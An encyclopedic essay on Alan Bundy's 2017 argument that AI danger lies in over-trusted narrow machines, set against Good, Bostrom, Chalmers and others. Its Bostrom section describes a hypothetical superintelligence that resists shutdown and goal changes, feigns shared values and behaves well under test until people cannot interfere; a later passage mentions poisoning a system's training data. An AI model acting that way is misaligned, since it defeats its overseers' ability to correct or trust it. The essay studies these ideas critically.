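# Alan Bundy's "Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity" (2017)

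## Alan Bundy and the warnings he answered

*Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* is a three-page opinion article by Alan Bundy, professor of automated reasoning at the University of Edinburgh, published in February 2017 in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Bundy argued that the danger from artificial intelligence comes from machines that are too dumb and that people trust too much, and that fear of superintelligent machines distracts from this danger. The manuscript is dated June 2016, about a year and a half after the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk publicly warned that AI might wipe out the human race.

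Bundy, born in 1947, took a doctorate in mathematical logic at Leicester and has worked at Edinburgh since 1971. His field, automated reasoning, involves building programs that prove theorems or draw conclusions by logic. Looking back in an interview for Archives of IT, *Professor Alan Bundy CBE* (2020), he picked out rippling, a technique that steers a proof by rewriting a formula until it has a shape the program can use. He also picked out MECHO, an early project that took mechanics problems in the English of school examinations, turned them into logical formulae, extracted the equations and solved them. He is not sceptical about what machines might one day do. When the physicist Roger Penrose came to Edinburgh and presented a proof about hexagons as the sort of thing a machine could never do, Bundy started a project to make a machine do that kind of reasoning.

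Bundy doubts the timetable. After the mathematician James Lighthill published a report on British AI research in 1973, funders cut their support and Bundy's department went from six permanent staff to four. Money returned in the 1980s with the government's Alvey programme, but results again fell short of expectations and another downturn followed. Bundy attributes these slumps to over-expectation. He told Archives of IT that it now comes less from academics than from industry, gave Musk as his example, and called worry about the singularity "mostly a lot of nonsense". In the article, he writes that he has "lived through too many AI hype cycles" to expect the latest one to succeed where the others failed.

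AI's history of missed deadlines is a decent reason to distrust predicted dates, but a weaker reason to think a very capable machine will never be built, as Bundy half conceded in the interview. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon once listed goals for the next ten years, and researchers reached some of them decades late. Missed deadlines are also no evidence of how a very capable machine would behave once built.

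### Terms

*Narrow AI* is a system that performs well at one task or a few related ones and cannot do others, such as a chess program that cannot drive a car. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. A *superintelligence* would far exceed humans in nearly every intellectual field. Writers have used *singularity* in many senses, and Bundy uses it for the point at which artificial intelligence exceeds human intelligence.

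An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bundy illustrates the fear with the roboticist Kevin Warwick's suggestion that superintelligent machines might "keep humans as pets or kill us all". Being kept as pets fits the second part of the definition, because humans would survive but without much of a future.

### From von Neumann to Musk

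Bundy traces the worry to the mathematician John von Neumann, whom he credits with the first use of the word "singularity". The evidence is a memoir, *John von Neumann*, in which his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Nothing in the remark concerns machine intelligence. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who did much to spread the word in its present sense, noticed this in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* and wrote that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Bundy's definition is closer to Vinge's use of the word than to von Neumann's.

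The argument about machines comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paragraph that Gizmodo reprinted, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who quote Good often omit that proviso.

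Good's deduction gives a reason to think that improvement could continue, but an explosion also requires the improvements to keep coming quickly. The design problems might get harder as fast as the designers get better, and Good's paragraph contains no reason to rule this out.

According to Bundy, the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that the singularity will arrive around 2045. Kurzweil based the date on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. If the trend continues, machines will rival human beings in speed and memory at about that time. Good's loop of machines designing machines does not depend on this trend, so Good could be right even if Kurzweil is wrong about hardware.

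The warnings that made headlines were much briefer. Hawking gave his in December 2014, when a reporter asked about his new writing system, which used a basic form of AI. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", the line Bundy quotes. In the rest of his answer, reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he described Good's loop, in which such a machine would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and added that humans could not compete because their biological evolution is slow.

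Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had spoken to students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that October. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, published his remarks in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. He said that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. He then asked for regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level, before saying that with AI "we're summoning the demon". The demon remark has drawn more attention than the request for oversight.

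Neither man offered much of an argument, though Musk had pointed to one. In August 2014 he told his Twitter followers to read a new book called *Superintelligence*, as Pasick (2014) reported in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*.

### Bostrom's argument

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the most careful version then in print of the worry that smart machines threaten humanity. Bostrom drops the word "singularity" as too muddled to be useful and reasons about goals instead.

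Bostrom starts from the possibility that the first superintelligence gets so far ahead of everyone else that its goals determine what happens next. To assess whether those goals would be good, he relies on the orthogonality thesis from his earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which does not imply kindness. He adds that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is much easier to program than human values. The same paper contains the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, including staying in operation, keeping the goal unaltered and acquiring resources.

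Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This goal is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out something its designers wanted, since they presumably also wanted to preserve the world in which the paperclips would be used. While the machine has modest abilities, it runs a production line to everyone's satisfaction. With abilities far beyond human ones, it can choose among many more plans, and the plans that yield the most paperclips use the most metal, energy and land. Switching the machine off or rewriting its goal would reduce the number of paperclips, so a plan that prevents both scores higher than one that allows either. The machine would treat people as possible obstacles and also as raw material, or in Bostrom's phrase "conveniently located atoms".

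Bostrom grants that a superintelligent machine might know what its makers meant, but he argues that it would still act on the goal in its program. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, even though it understood that they would object. Knowing their wishes would mainly help it pretend to share them until they could no longer interfere.

Bostrom therefore warns that a good track record doesn't show that smarter systems will always be safer. Better driverless cars have fewer accidents, but he thinks the pattern reverses at some point: "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". His reason is that a machine with a bad goal and enough ability would do best by behaving well under test. Bundy could accept the first half of Bostrom's sentence without changing his article. They disagree about whether the second half describes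 anything worth worrying about yet.

The argument does not depend on malice, since the paperclip machine has no grudge against anyone. The Singularity Institute, a Californian research group with the same concern, made this point under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". The argument does not depend on Moore's Law either. The institute suspected that AI would need new insight in software more than faster hardware, and Bostrom says that his case need not rest on extending growth curves. He also gives no near date. He thought superintelligence somewhat likely this century, but in his preface he denies that the argument assumes "we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

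Two of his defenders complained in late 2016 that critics kept missing this last point. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had asked fellow researchers when superintelligence would arrive. When 67.5 percent answered that it was more than 25 years away, he put that beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that experts did not see a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that a distant catastrophe can still be worth preparing for, as with climate change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had himself answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That is a single case, and Bundy could cite several decades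 of failed AI forecasts in reply, but the argument for preparation does not depend on it.

Bostrom's argument depends on one system gaining a lead nobody can overturn, and on its makers failing to give it a goal people could live with. He admits there are "loose ends" here and spends later chapters on them. He also says in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

Bundy does not mention Bostrom in his manuscript or cite his book *Superintelligence*. He names Hawking, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, von Neumann, Kurzweil, Good and Warwick. So when he attacks the idea of a singularity and the use of Moore's Law to predict one, he is answering Kurzweil rather than Bostrom, who had already set both aside.

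### The debate in the journal

*Communications of the ACM* had already covered this dispute in October 2015, when it published *Rise of Concerns About AI* by Thomas Dietterich, president of the main American society for AI research, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. In a paragraph quoted in a forum post titled *(misleading title removed)*, Dietterich and Horvitz imagine a self-driving car that takes literally an order to reach the airport as quickly as possible and runs over pedestrians at 300 miles an hour. They treat an out-of-control superintelligence as the same kind of problem, in which people have failed to instruct the machine correctly. Bundy cites the article and attributes the threats it describes to machines being too dumb.

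Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) did answer Bostrom by name, in *AI Dangers*, published that February on the page after Bundy's article ends. Devdatt Dubhashi is a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology, and Shalom Lappin works on linguistics and philosophy at the University of Gothenburg. They challenged both *Superintelligence* and a book by the mathematician Olle Häggström. They dismiss Kurzweil quickly, arguing that Moore's Law is about hardware and that progress in AI comes in irregular spurts. They call Bostrom's argument "more subtle" and retell the paperclip example fairly.

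They object that much of the case, if not all of it, rests on "mere logical possibility". The appearance of superintelligent agents is logically possible, but so are any number of other disasters. Before acting on a threat, they say, people need an estimate of its likelihood and enough understanding of the underlying science to design a response. In their view, climate change and gene editing meet that test but superintelligence does not, because the nearest existing technology is still primitive. That technology is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. They judge the chance of a singularity "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and think the real threat from AI is the loss of jobs.

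The charge fairly describes part of Bostrom's case. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is logically possible, as he notes in a footnote to the 2012 paper. But he also makes claims about what is likely, such as that simple goals are easier to build into an AI than humane ones, and that most goals give a capable agent a reason to gather resources. Dubhashi and Lappin estimate whether superintelligence will arrive soon, but they do not really engage with these claims about what would follow if it arrived at all.

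The same mismatch affects their claim that most leading researchers share their view of the odds. Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell's summary, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Both claims could be accurate, since a researcher may think that such a machine is a long way off and that it will be dangerous when it arrives.

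Their demand for understanding is harder to answer, because it is not obvious that anyone can prepare usefully for a technology that nobody yet understands. Dubhashi and Lappin make an exception for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, because it ties its concerns to real machine learning. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective does not include the vase. The robot has a misspecified goal and very ordinary abilities, so the two critics seem to accept Bostrom's mechanism at that scale but reject extrapolating it to a threat to the human race.

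## Bundy's case that the danger is machines that are too dumb

A cleaning robot that breaks a vase is the sort of machine Bundy worries about too, but he explains the damage differently. Bostrom's machines do harm because they pursue the wrong goal well. Bundy's do harm because people give them work they cannot do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Faster hardware will not produce a singularity by itself, because progress in AI also needs new algorithms and the new concepts behind them.
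2. Intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which machines are climbing towards the human level and past it.
3. AI systems perform extremely well in small areas and fail everywhere else, and this is unlikely to change in the foreseeable future.
4. People see a machine succeed at something hard and infer that it must be clever in general.
5. They therefore use it for tasks beyond its scope, where its mistakes threaten individual people, though not humanity.
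6. Fear of superintelligence distracts from this danger, which is already here.

### Sloman's design space

Bundy's second step is to attack the *linear model of intelligence*, the view that animals, people and machines can all be ranked on one scale, which he compares to IQ. For the alternative, he cites a 1995 paper by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham.

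Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, summarised the idea a year later. *Design space* contains all possible designs for a system that behaves, whether an animal, a robot or a program. *Niche space* contains all possible sets of requirements a design might have to meet. To evaluate a design, one checks how well it meets the requirements of a particular niche, and the result is usually a list of trade-offs. A newborn deer can run with the herd, while a newborn human cannot walk but can learn far more later. Similarly, a machine that could pass for a person in conversation might be unable to learn to fly an airliner.

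As Sloman (2008) put it in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, comparing two designs need not yield a number or a total ordering, meaning a ranking that settles the relative position of any two items. If one machine is better at chess and another at driving, neither ranks above the other until somebody decides how much chess counts against driving. There is no clear point at which machines like these overtake people, which is a good objection to putting a date on the singularity.

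Sloman's framework is a weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence, since a machine that beat people on every dimension would outrank them however the dimensions were weighted. Sloman also lists generality as a dimension for evaluating a system, alongside speed, running costs and accuracy, so AI could advance on that too. He was himself trying to work out how to build agents with human-like powers. He left open whether a program that started by writing low-level code could later invent better programming languages for itself, which would be a small version of Good's loop. His framework therefore does not make general machines unlikely. Bundy's case that they are unlikely depends on his observation that actual AI systems are narrow.

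### Four narrow champions

Bundy gives four examples. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 (Bundy gives the year as 1996, when Kasparov won their first match). Deep Blue could only play chess, and a person had to move its pieces. Boss, a self-driving car from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, won the Pentagon's Urban Challenge for driverless vehicles in 2007, but it could only drive. IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and it also needed a person to place its stones.

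Watson and AlphaGo fit Bundy's argument less easily, because their makers had started to adapt them for other uses. IBM was developing versions of Watson for healthcare, publishing and toys, and DeepMind had applied similar techniques to other board games. Bundy replies that each new application was as narrow as the original.

Bundy grants that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but he doesn't expect it soon. He thinks science can understand all of human cognition, and that people will surely be able to emulate it once it does. John McCarthy had advocated the goal at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and sixty years later Bundy saw no reason for progress to speed up. He points to commonsense reasoning, where a 2015 review by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus found advances in reasoning about time and space but many intractable problems. He also considers a "Big Switch" that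 would send each task to a suitable narrow system. He says most researchers thought this inadequate because people routinely combine several mental processes, which a switch would not integrate.

### Over-trust

Inferring general ability from one success works well enough with people. In his *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* (2017), Bundy explains the habit by pointing out that before AI, every intelligent system was a general one, though animals varied widely in capacity, so it is natural to assume that a Go champion could at least cope with driving a car. He calls narrow AI systems "idiot savants", an old and now offensive term for people with one exceptional skill and severe disabilities. He praises the report under review, by the White House's National Science and Technology Council, for ignoring the singularity, but complains that it did not discuss teaching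 the public the difference between narrow and general AI.

The result is *over-trust*, which means relying on a system for tasks it cannot do, often because it did well at another task. Bundy imagines a medical system that recommends the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range, and mentions a real crash of a self-driving car in an unanticipated situation. The evidence is thin because the medical case is hypothetical and Bundy does not show that anyone trusted the car because of its success at something else. He does explain why AI differs from other software, which also has bugs and limits. People don't expect a payroll program to diagnose an illness, but they expect more of a program that has shown some intelligence.

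The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a similar warning in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). He feared that people would overestimate their "thinking tools", "prematurely ceding authority to them far beyond their competence" (quoted in Maden 2024, *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*). He also worried that people would lose skills they no longer practised, such as medical diagnosis. That problem could get worse as machines improved, so his concern is a little broader than Bundy's.

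### The remedies

Bundy wants AI systems to contain a model of their own scope and limitations. A system could then recognise when a task is unsuitable and warn its users that it needs help, or that they should not use it at all. He would make this the designers' duty. Borning (1987) had already raised the underlying complaint in the same journal, writing in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that a computer system typically gives no indication that it has exceeded the limits of its capabilities.

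Large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text and usable for many tasks, still often gave false answers instead of admitting ignorance in 2025. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong, so it almost never admitted that it lacked the right answer. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong, which means it still gave a false answer to a third of the questions it failed to get right. OpenAI partly blamed tests that count only correct answers, because guessing can raise a model's score on them while saying "I don't know" cannot. Newer models have replaced both of these, but the comparison suggests that developers can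 make a model much better at admitting ignorance without making it more knowledgeable.

Bundy also wants systems to explain their reasoning so that users can understand and agree with it. Bundy's review has the better argument for this, which is that doctors take professional responsibility for their decisions and so cannot accept a machine's diagnosis without some account of how the machine reached it. Such accounts are hard to extract from statistical machine learning, the method behind most of the successes that were encouraging people to trust AI.

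His last remedy is better ways to verify that a system behaves as it should, which is difficult because AI systems behave in open-ended ways. Bundy adds that they are "increasingly self improving", so the warnings, explanations and checks must keep pace with their abilities. He doesn't say how they would do so. Describing AI systems as self-improving is also odd in an article that plays down Good's worry.

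### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Bundy argues that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people were "stupid enough" to let one unleash weapons of mass destruction by itself. He thinks they came close with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", which President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983. Bundy credits it to Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller.

Bundy writes that satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch and powerful x-ray lasers would destroy the missiles from space as they climbed. The system would have only seconds to respond, which ruled out a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve a machine's decision before it takes effect. Bundy was among many computer scientists who argued that the most likely outcome was a false alarm that would trigger the war SDI was supposed to prevent. He does not explain how a defensive system would start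 a war. But the x-ray laser that Teller promoted drew its power from a nuclear explosion, so a false alarm could have set off nuclear weapons in space, and Soviet commanders might well have taken that for an attack.

Bundy mentions two earlier false alarms, in which a moonrise and a flock of geese triggered missile early-warning systems. The moonrise is well documented. According to Borning, on 5 October 1960 the American warning centre NORAD received an indication of a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. A new radar at Thule in Greenland had picked up the rising moon, which nobody had thought about when specifying the system. The National Security Archive also records the incident. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, points out that some accounts of the reaction describe a calm check and others something like panic. Scientists fixed the problem within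 weeks.

The story about the geese is more doubtful. Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, places it in the 1950s and calls it part of "the lore of the nuclear age". In his version, the geese set off the Distant Early Warning Line, a radar system, and were mistaken for Soviet bombers rather than missiles. He describes in more detail a flock of swans over Turkey that was mistaken for unidentified jets in November 1956, during the Suez crisis. There were three other misleading reports of military activity that same night.

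Bundy says that a human in the loop prevented disaster in these systems, and a later alarm supports him. In June 1980 a faulty chip made displays at the US bomber command show incoming missiles, and crews started the engines of their B-52s. Officers conferred, noticed that the indications followed no logical pattern and that NORAD had detected nothing, and cancelled the alert after about three minutes. Borning judged that the US had been nowhere near launching its missiles, mainly because the procedures left time for human judgement. But he and Bracken feared that things could go differently in a crisis, when officers already half expect an attack and several warnings may arrive together, which would make human approval a weaker safeguard.

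A related argument came from Edinburgh. In *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, written with a group called Computing and Social Responsibility, Thompson opposed letting computers launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. Thompson argued that such a system would be unsafe even if the hardware were reliable and the software met its specification exactly, because nobody can list every relevant circumstance in advance. A billing program may follow its rule perfectly and still send a customer a bill for £0.00. The company can apologise and correct the rule, but after a mistaken missile launch there may be nobody left to correct the system. Simulations don't solve this, since they repeat the designers' assumptions. The argument also raises a problem for Bundy's first remedy, because if designers overlook a circumstance such as a moonrise, the machine's model of its own limits may omit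 it too.

Bundy recalls that a group from Edinburgh met UK Ministry of Defence scientists involved with SDI, who admitted they shared the group's analysis. He writes that the programme was afterwards "quietly dropped by morphing it into a saner programme".

Bundy is right that SDI morphed. President George H. W. Bush turned it towards protection against limited strikes in January 1991, according to the encyclopedia article *The Strategic Defense Initiative*. In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin renamed the organisation and put defence against shorter-range missiles first. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star Wars'* reported at the time that the new body closely resembled what SDI had already become. But SDI hardly ended quietly. Aspin publicly declared the "Star Wars" era over, and by then the programme had cost more than $30 billion, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US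 Congress. Bundy also says the computer scientists argued their case "successfully". They may have persuaded the people they met, but Lang (2018), in *SMDC History*, an official Army account, attributes the end of SDI to the collapse of the Soviet Union.

The case for keeping such a system away from nuclear weapons does not depend on who ended SDI, but it qualifies Bundy's title and contradicts his abstract, which says that dumb machines threaten individuals "but not humanity". Motherboard covered the article under the line "Crappy AI is more likely to be our downfall", which is closer to the SDI passage than to the abstract. The machine in that passage is so dangerous because it controls weapons, and a clever machine with the same control could be dangerous too. Bundy's second example of a fast automated failure is the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading contributed to a sudden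 plunge in American share prices. The crash shows how exposed a society can be to such systems, but it was far from an existential risk.

### Dietterich and Horvitz's five risks

Dietterich and Horvitz list five kinds of risk in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, and Bundy blames all of them on dumbness.

Bugs fit Bundy's claim best. Dietterich and Horvitz include under bugs both programming errors and the problem of making a learned system behave well in situations its designers did not foresee. The second problem is close to Bundy's example of the car.

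Cyberattacks fit Bundy's argument less well. An attacker might corrupt the data a system learns from or alter its built-in preferences. A smarter system might detect the tampering, but the damage begins with a capable human attacker, and a more capable system could do more damage once the attacker controlled it.

The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" risk is that machines carry out instructions too literally. An example is a car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and drives at 125 miles an hour (the speed in the journal's online text). If the car cannot work out what its passenger means, Bundy is right to call it dumb, and more intelligence would fix the problem. But Bostrom's paperclip machine may understand what people mean and still follow the goal in its program, in which case more intelligence would make it more dangerous.

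Shared autonomy means passing control back and forth between a machine and a person. Airline accidents have followed misunderstandings when pilots took over from autopilots, because a pilot who hasn't been paying close attention lacks a detailed picture of the situation. The autopilot's competence contributes to this problem along with its limits, since pilots would be unlikely to stop watching an autopilot that failed often. This is a problem for Bundy's remedy of having machines call for human help, because the person called may not be ready to help.

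Bundy's claim fails for the last kind of risk, which is economic. Dietterich and Horvitz attribute this risk to "increasingly competent automation", which may widen inequality. A machine takes over someone's job because it does the work well enough.

They also urge computer scientists to keep studying how people might lose control of machine intelligence, even if the risk is very small and far in the future. Bundy says that they downplay such concerns, which is fair, but he leaves out this recommendation.

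### A zoo of machines

Bundy expects future AI to remain "super-intelligent in a narrow area and incredibly dumb everywhere else". He thinks the areas of success will grow and the areas of dumbness will shrink but not disappear, even when scientists understand human cognition deeply. He borrows a comparison with flight from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. People now know how birds fly and could build ever more accurate imitations, but the cost would keep rising, and aeroplanes, helicopters and paragliders already let people fly well enough. He likewise predicts a "zoo" of very different machines, each with the level of intelligence its task requires.

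The comparison gives a good reason not to copy the human mind in detail, but a weaker reason to expect only specialised machines. An aeroplane flies faster and carries more than a bird even though it works very differently inside, so a general machine might also work quite differently from a brain. Boden's point about cost could even favour generality if one system for many tasks were cheaper to build than many separate systems, as the later spread of large language models suggests it can be.

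Bundy applies the same view to the fear that AI will automate most jobs, which he calls another potential existential threat. Coalitions of narrow systems would each automate small tasks, one per system. People would orchestrate them, recognise when a system was out of its depth and handle unusual cases. Workers would become far more productive and services cheaper, which might lead to more services. Bundy leaves open whether everyone would still have a living income and satisfying work, and considers this more a political question than a technical one. In his review, he is more pessimistic and warns that jobs may disappear faster than new ones appear, causing a period of mass unemployment.

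The people in such a coalition would supply the integration that Bundy found missing from the Big Switch. His forecast therefore depends on machines staying bad at integration. If one machine learned to assign tasks and catch failures, the coalition could do general work even though every other member stayed narrow.

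## Whether AI systems stay narrow

Bundy's coalition of narrow systems would need people to run it only if the systems stayed narrow. In an exchange of letters with Bundy in the journal, a reader named Myriam Abramson soon disputed that they would. She called it a "false premise" to use four systems designed to be narrow as evidence that smart machines are harmless. She said the four examples left out deep learning, which had brought computer vision and speech recognition to about human level on some benchmarks, and a DeepMind game-playing program that could see the board and move its own pieces. She could also imagine general intelligence spread through communication networks and tens of millions of connected devices.

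Bundy replied that the systems were narrow partly by design, but also because nobody had yet achieved AGI, "a goal that still looks distant". He had picked the four systems because people cite them most often as signs of progress. He thought Abramson's letter showed how easily people extrapolate from success in one area to success everywhere.

That is a fair response to part of her letter, since a program that moves its own pieces is still a game player, and connecting many household devices does not obviously produce a mind. But I don't think it answers her point about the sample.

 

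IBM wanted a chess champion, and the team behind Boss wanted to win a driving contest. The winners of such contests will be specialists whether or not anyone knows how to build something more general. Bundy also extrapolates from sixty years of slow progress to the foreseeable future.

A second letter, *Address the Consequences of AI in Advance*, replied to Bundy and to Dubhashi and Lappin, and suggested that AGI may be only one conceptual breakthrough away. Nobody in 2017 could have known how many breakthroughs were missing, but the first step of Bundy's own argument makes the suggestion hard to dismiss. If progress depends more on new concepts than on faster chips, nobody can predict the next breakthrough from a trend line, and it could come early as easily as late.

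### What many dimensions rule out

Bundy's argument that intelligence has many dimensions rules out a single ranking, but it doesn't rule out a machine that beats people on every dimension. Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, that a machine may not need to beat people on every dimension to be a threat.

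Russell was answering Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell says this is "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because people allow it.

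Bundy never says that such comparisons are meaningless, but the chimpanzee example counts against him too. One species can gain control over another if it is ahead on the dimensions that give control, even if it is not ahead on every dimension. Russell does not list the dimensions that give control. People are also very far ahead of chimpanzees in language, planning and toolmaking, so the example is weaker evidence about a machine that is slightly ahead in some of these and far behind in others.

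In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers had already restated Good's argument so that it does not depend on a general measure of intelligence. He and Bundy agree on several points. Chalmers thought software was the main bottleneck, distrusted forecasts based on hardware, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He still thought the argument for an intelligence explosion deserved to be taken seriously.

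His version uses two capacities. G is one that helps a system build systems with more of the same capacity, such as programming ability. H is any capacity people care about, such as skill at science or war. Let G(x) be how much of the first capacity system x has, and G′(x) the most that x could build into another system. Chalmers assumes that people can build a machine with more G than they have. He also assumes that if one system has more G than another, its G′ is larger by at least the same ratio. Then:

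1. People build a machine whose G is δ times their own, where δ is greater than 1.
2. By the second assumption, the machine's G′ is at least δ times the human G′.
3. The human G′ is at least as large as the G of the machine that people built, so this machine can build another with at least δ times its own G.
4. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, so the nth has at least δⁿ times the human level of G.

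If δ is 1.1, so that each machine's level is 10% higher than the last, the 49th machine would have more than 100 times the human level. If enough G guarantees any given level of H, then H explodes too.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. Chalmers acknowledges that a 10 percent gain might lead to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21 percent, however many machines followed. He thinks growing returns are more likely, because the fairly small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. This single example is suggestive but doesn't establish the ratio between one gain and the next.

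The link between G and H might also fail, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Programs might keep getting better at programming without getting any better at science, diplomacy or war. Chalmers considers the strength of such links an open question, but suspects that enough of them hold. Bundy's examples are good evidence for this obstacle, since Deep Blue reached the top in chess without gaining any ability to drive. His best objection to Good therefore depends on the empirical question of whether abilities in AI systems rise together.

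### Bundy after 2017

In 2020 Bundy still thought that AI systems were narrow, and he again used Go, driving and *Jeopardy!* as examples. He told Archives of IT that the expectation of building "very general intelligences" was "unrealistic". He described a system for diagnosing heart disease that, given a patient with cancer, reports a peculiar kind of heart disease, and mentioned image recognisers that might take a car for an ostrich. He expected disillusion when people noticed such limits, but no collapse like the one after Lighthill's report, because machine learning now had commercial successes. He thought statistical learning was not "the complete answer" and wanted to combine it with symbolic reasoning, his own field.

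The interview took place more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2023 language models were a main topic of a journal issue that he helped to introduce, but Bundy, Chater and Muggleton (2023), in *Introduction to ‘Cognitive artificial intelligence’*, make no forecast about AGI. The opinions on language models belong mostly to the contributors whose papers they summarise:

- Wahlster asks whether the models are "super-parrots" or a milestone towards humanlike understanding of dialogue, and presents some limitations of ChatGPT.
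- Pavlick considers two reasons for thinking that the models have little to do with human cognition, namely that they lack symbols and that their words have no connection to the world. She finds both "not proven".
- Chater argues that people achieve so much because they cooperate, by working out what they would agree on if they could discuss it. Language models may skip this step.

Chater's view is relevant to Russell's chimpanzee example, because cooperation may be one of the abilities that gave people control. Bundy's paper in the issue, written with Li, is about programs that repair faulty logical theories, so it doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about general machines. But the three editors mention that language models can do many open-ended language tasks, often at close to human level on some measures. Such systems are hard to call narrow in the sense Bundy used in his 2017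 article.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, reject the linear model of intelligence as firmly as Bundy does in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). However, they deny that labelling a car as an ostrich proves that a machine understands nothing. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. Any single score requires someone to decide how much each task counts, and two about equally plausible schemes might give the same system very different scores.

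Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because people are not used to AI's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A strange intelligence may have superhuman insight in a field and still make errors there that few people would make. Such errors reveal blind spots, but people have them too, and nobody treats optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite work by Ilyas and colleagues on images subtly altered to fool a classifier. The classifiers were responding consistently to features in the data that people cannot see, so their mistakes were not random.

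The same reasoning weakens the optimists' case. A high IQ test score may go with wider abilities in people, but it does not show that a machine has them.

Bundy could accept much of this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from brains, much as Bundy expects areas of dumbness to shrink without disappearing. But they see no sharp break between narrow and general systems, and his argument depends on one. If generality comes in degrees, machines can become much more general while still making ridiculous mistakes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also repeat the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that anyone who waits for AI to become humanlike before worrying about superintelligence may be caught off guard.

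### How broad the models of 2026 are

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, can do a much wider range of tasks than Deep Blue. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and it designed three working electronic devices from scratch. It solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also took the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and formalised it in 30 hours, writing it out so that a computer can check every step. Formalisation is part of automated reasoning, the field in which Bundy spent his career. Fable and the restricted Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so this range of abilities belongs to one model rather than several specialised ones.

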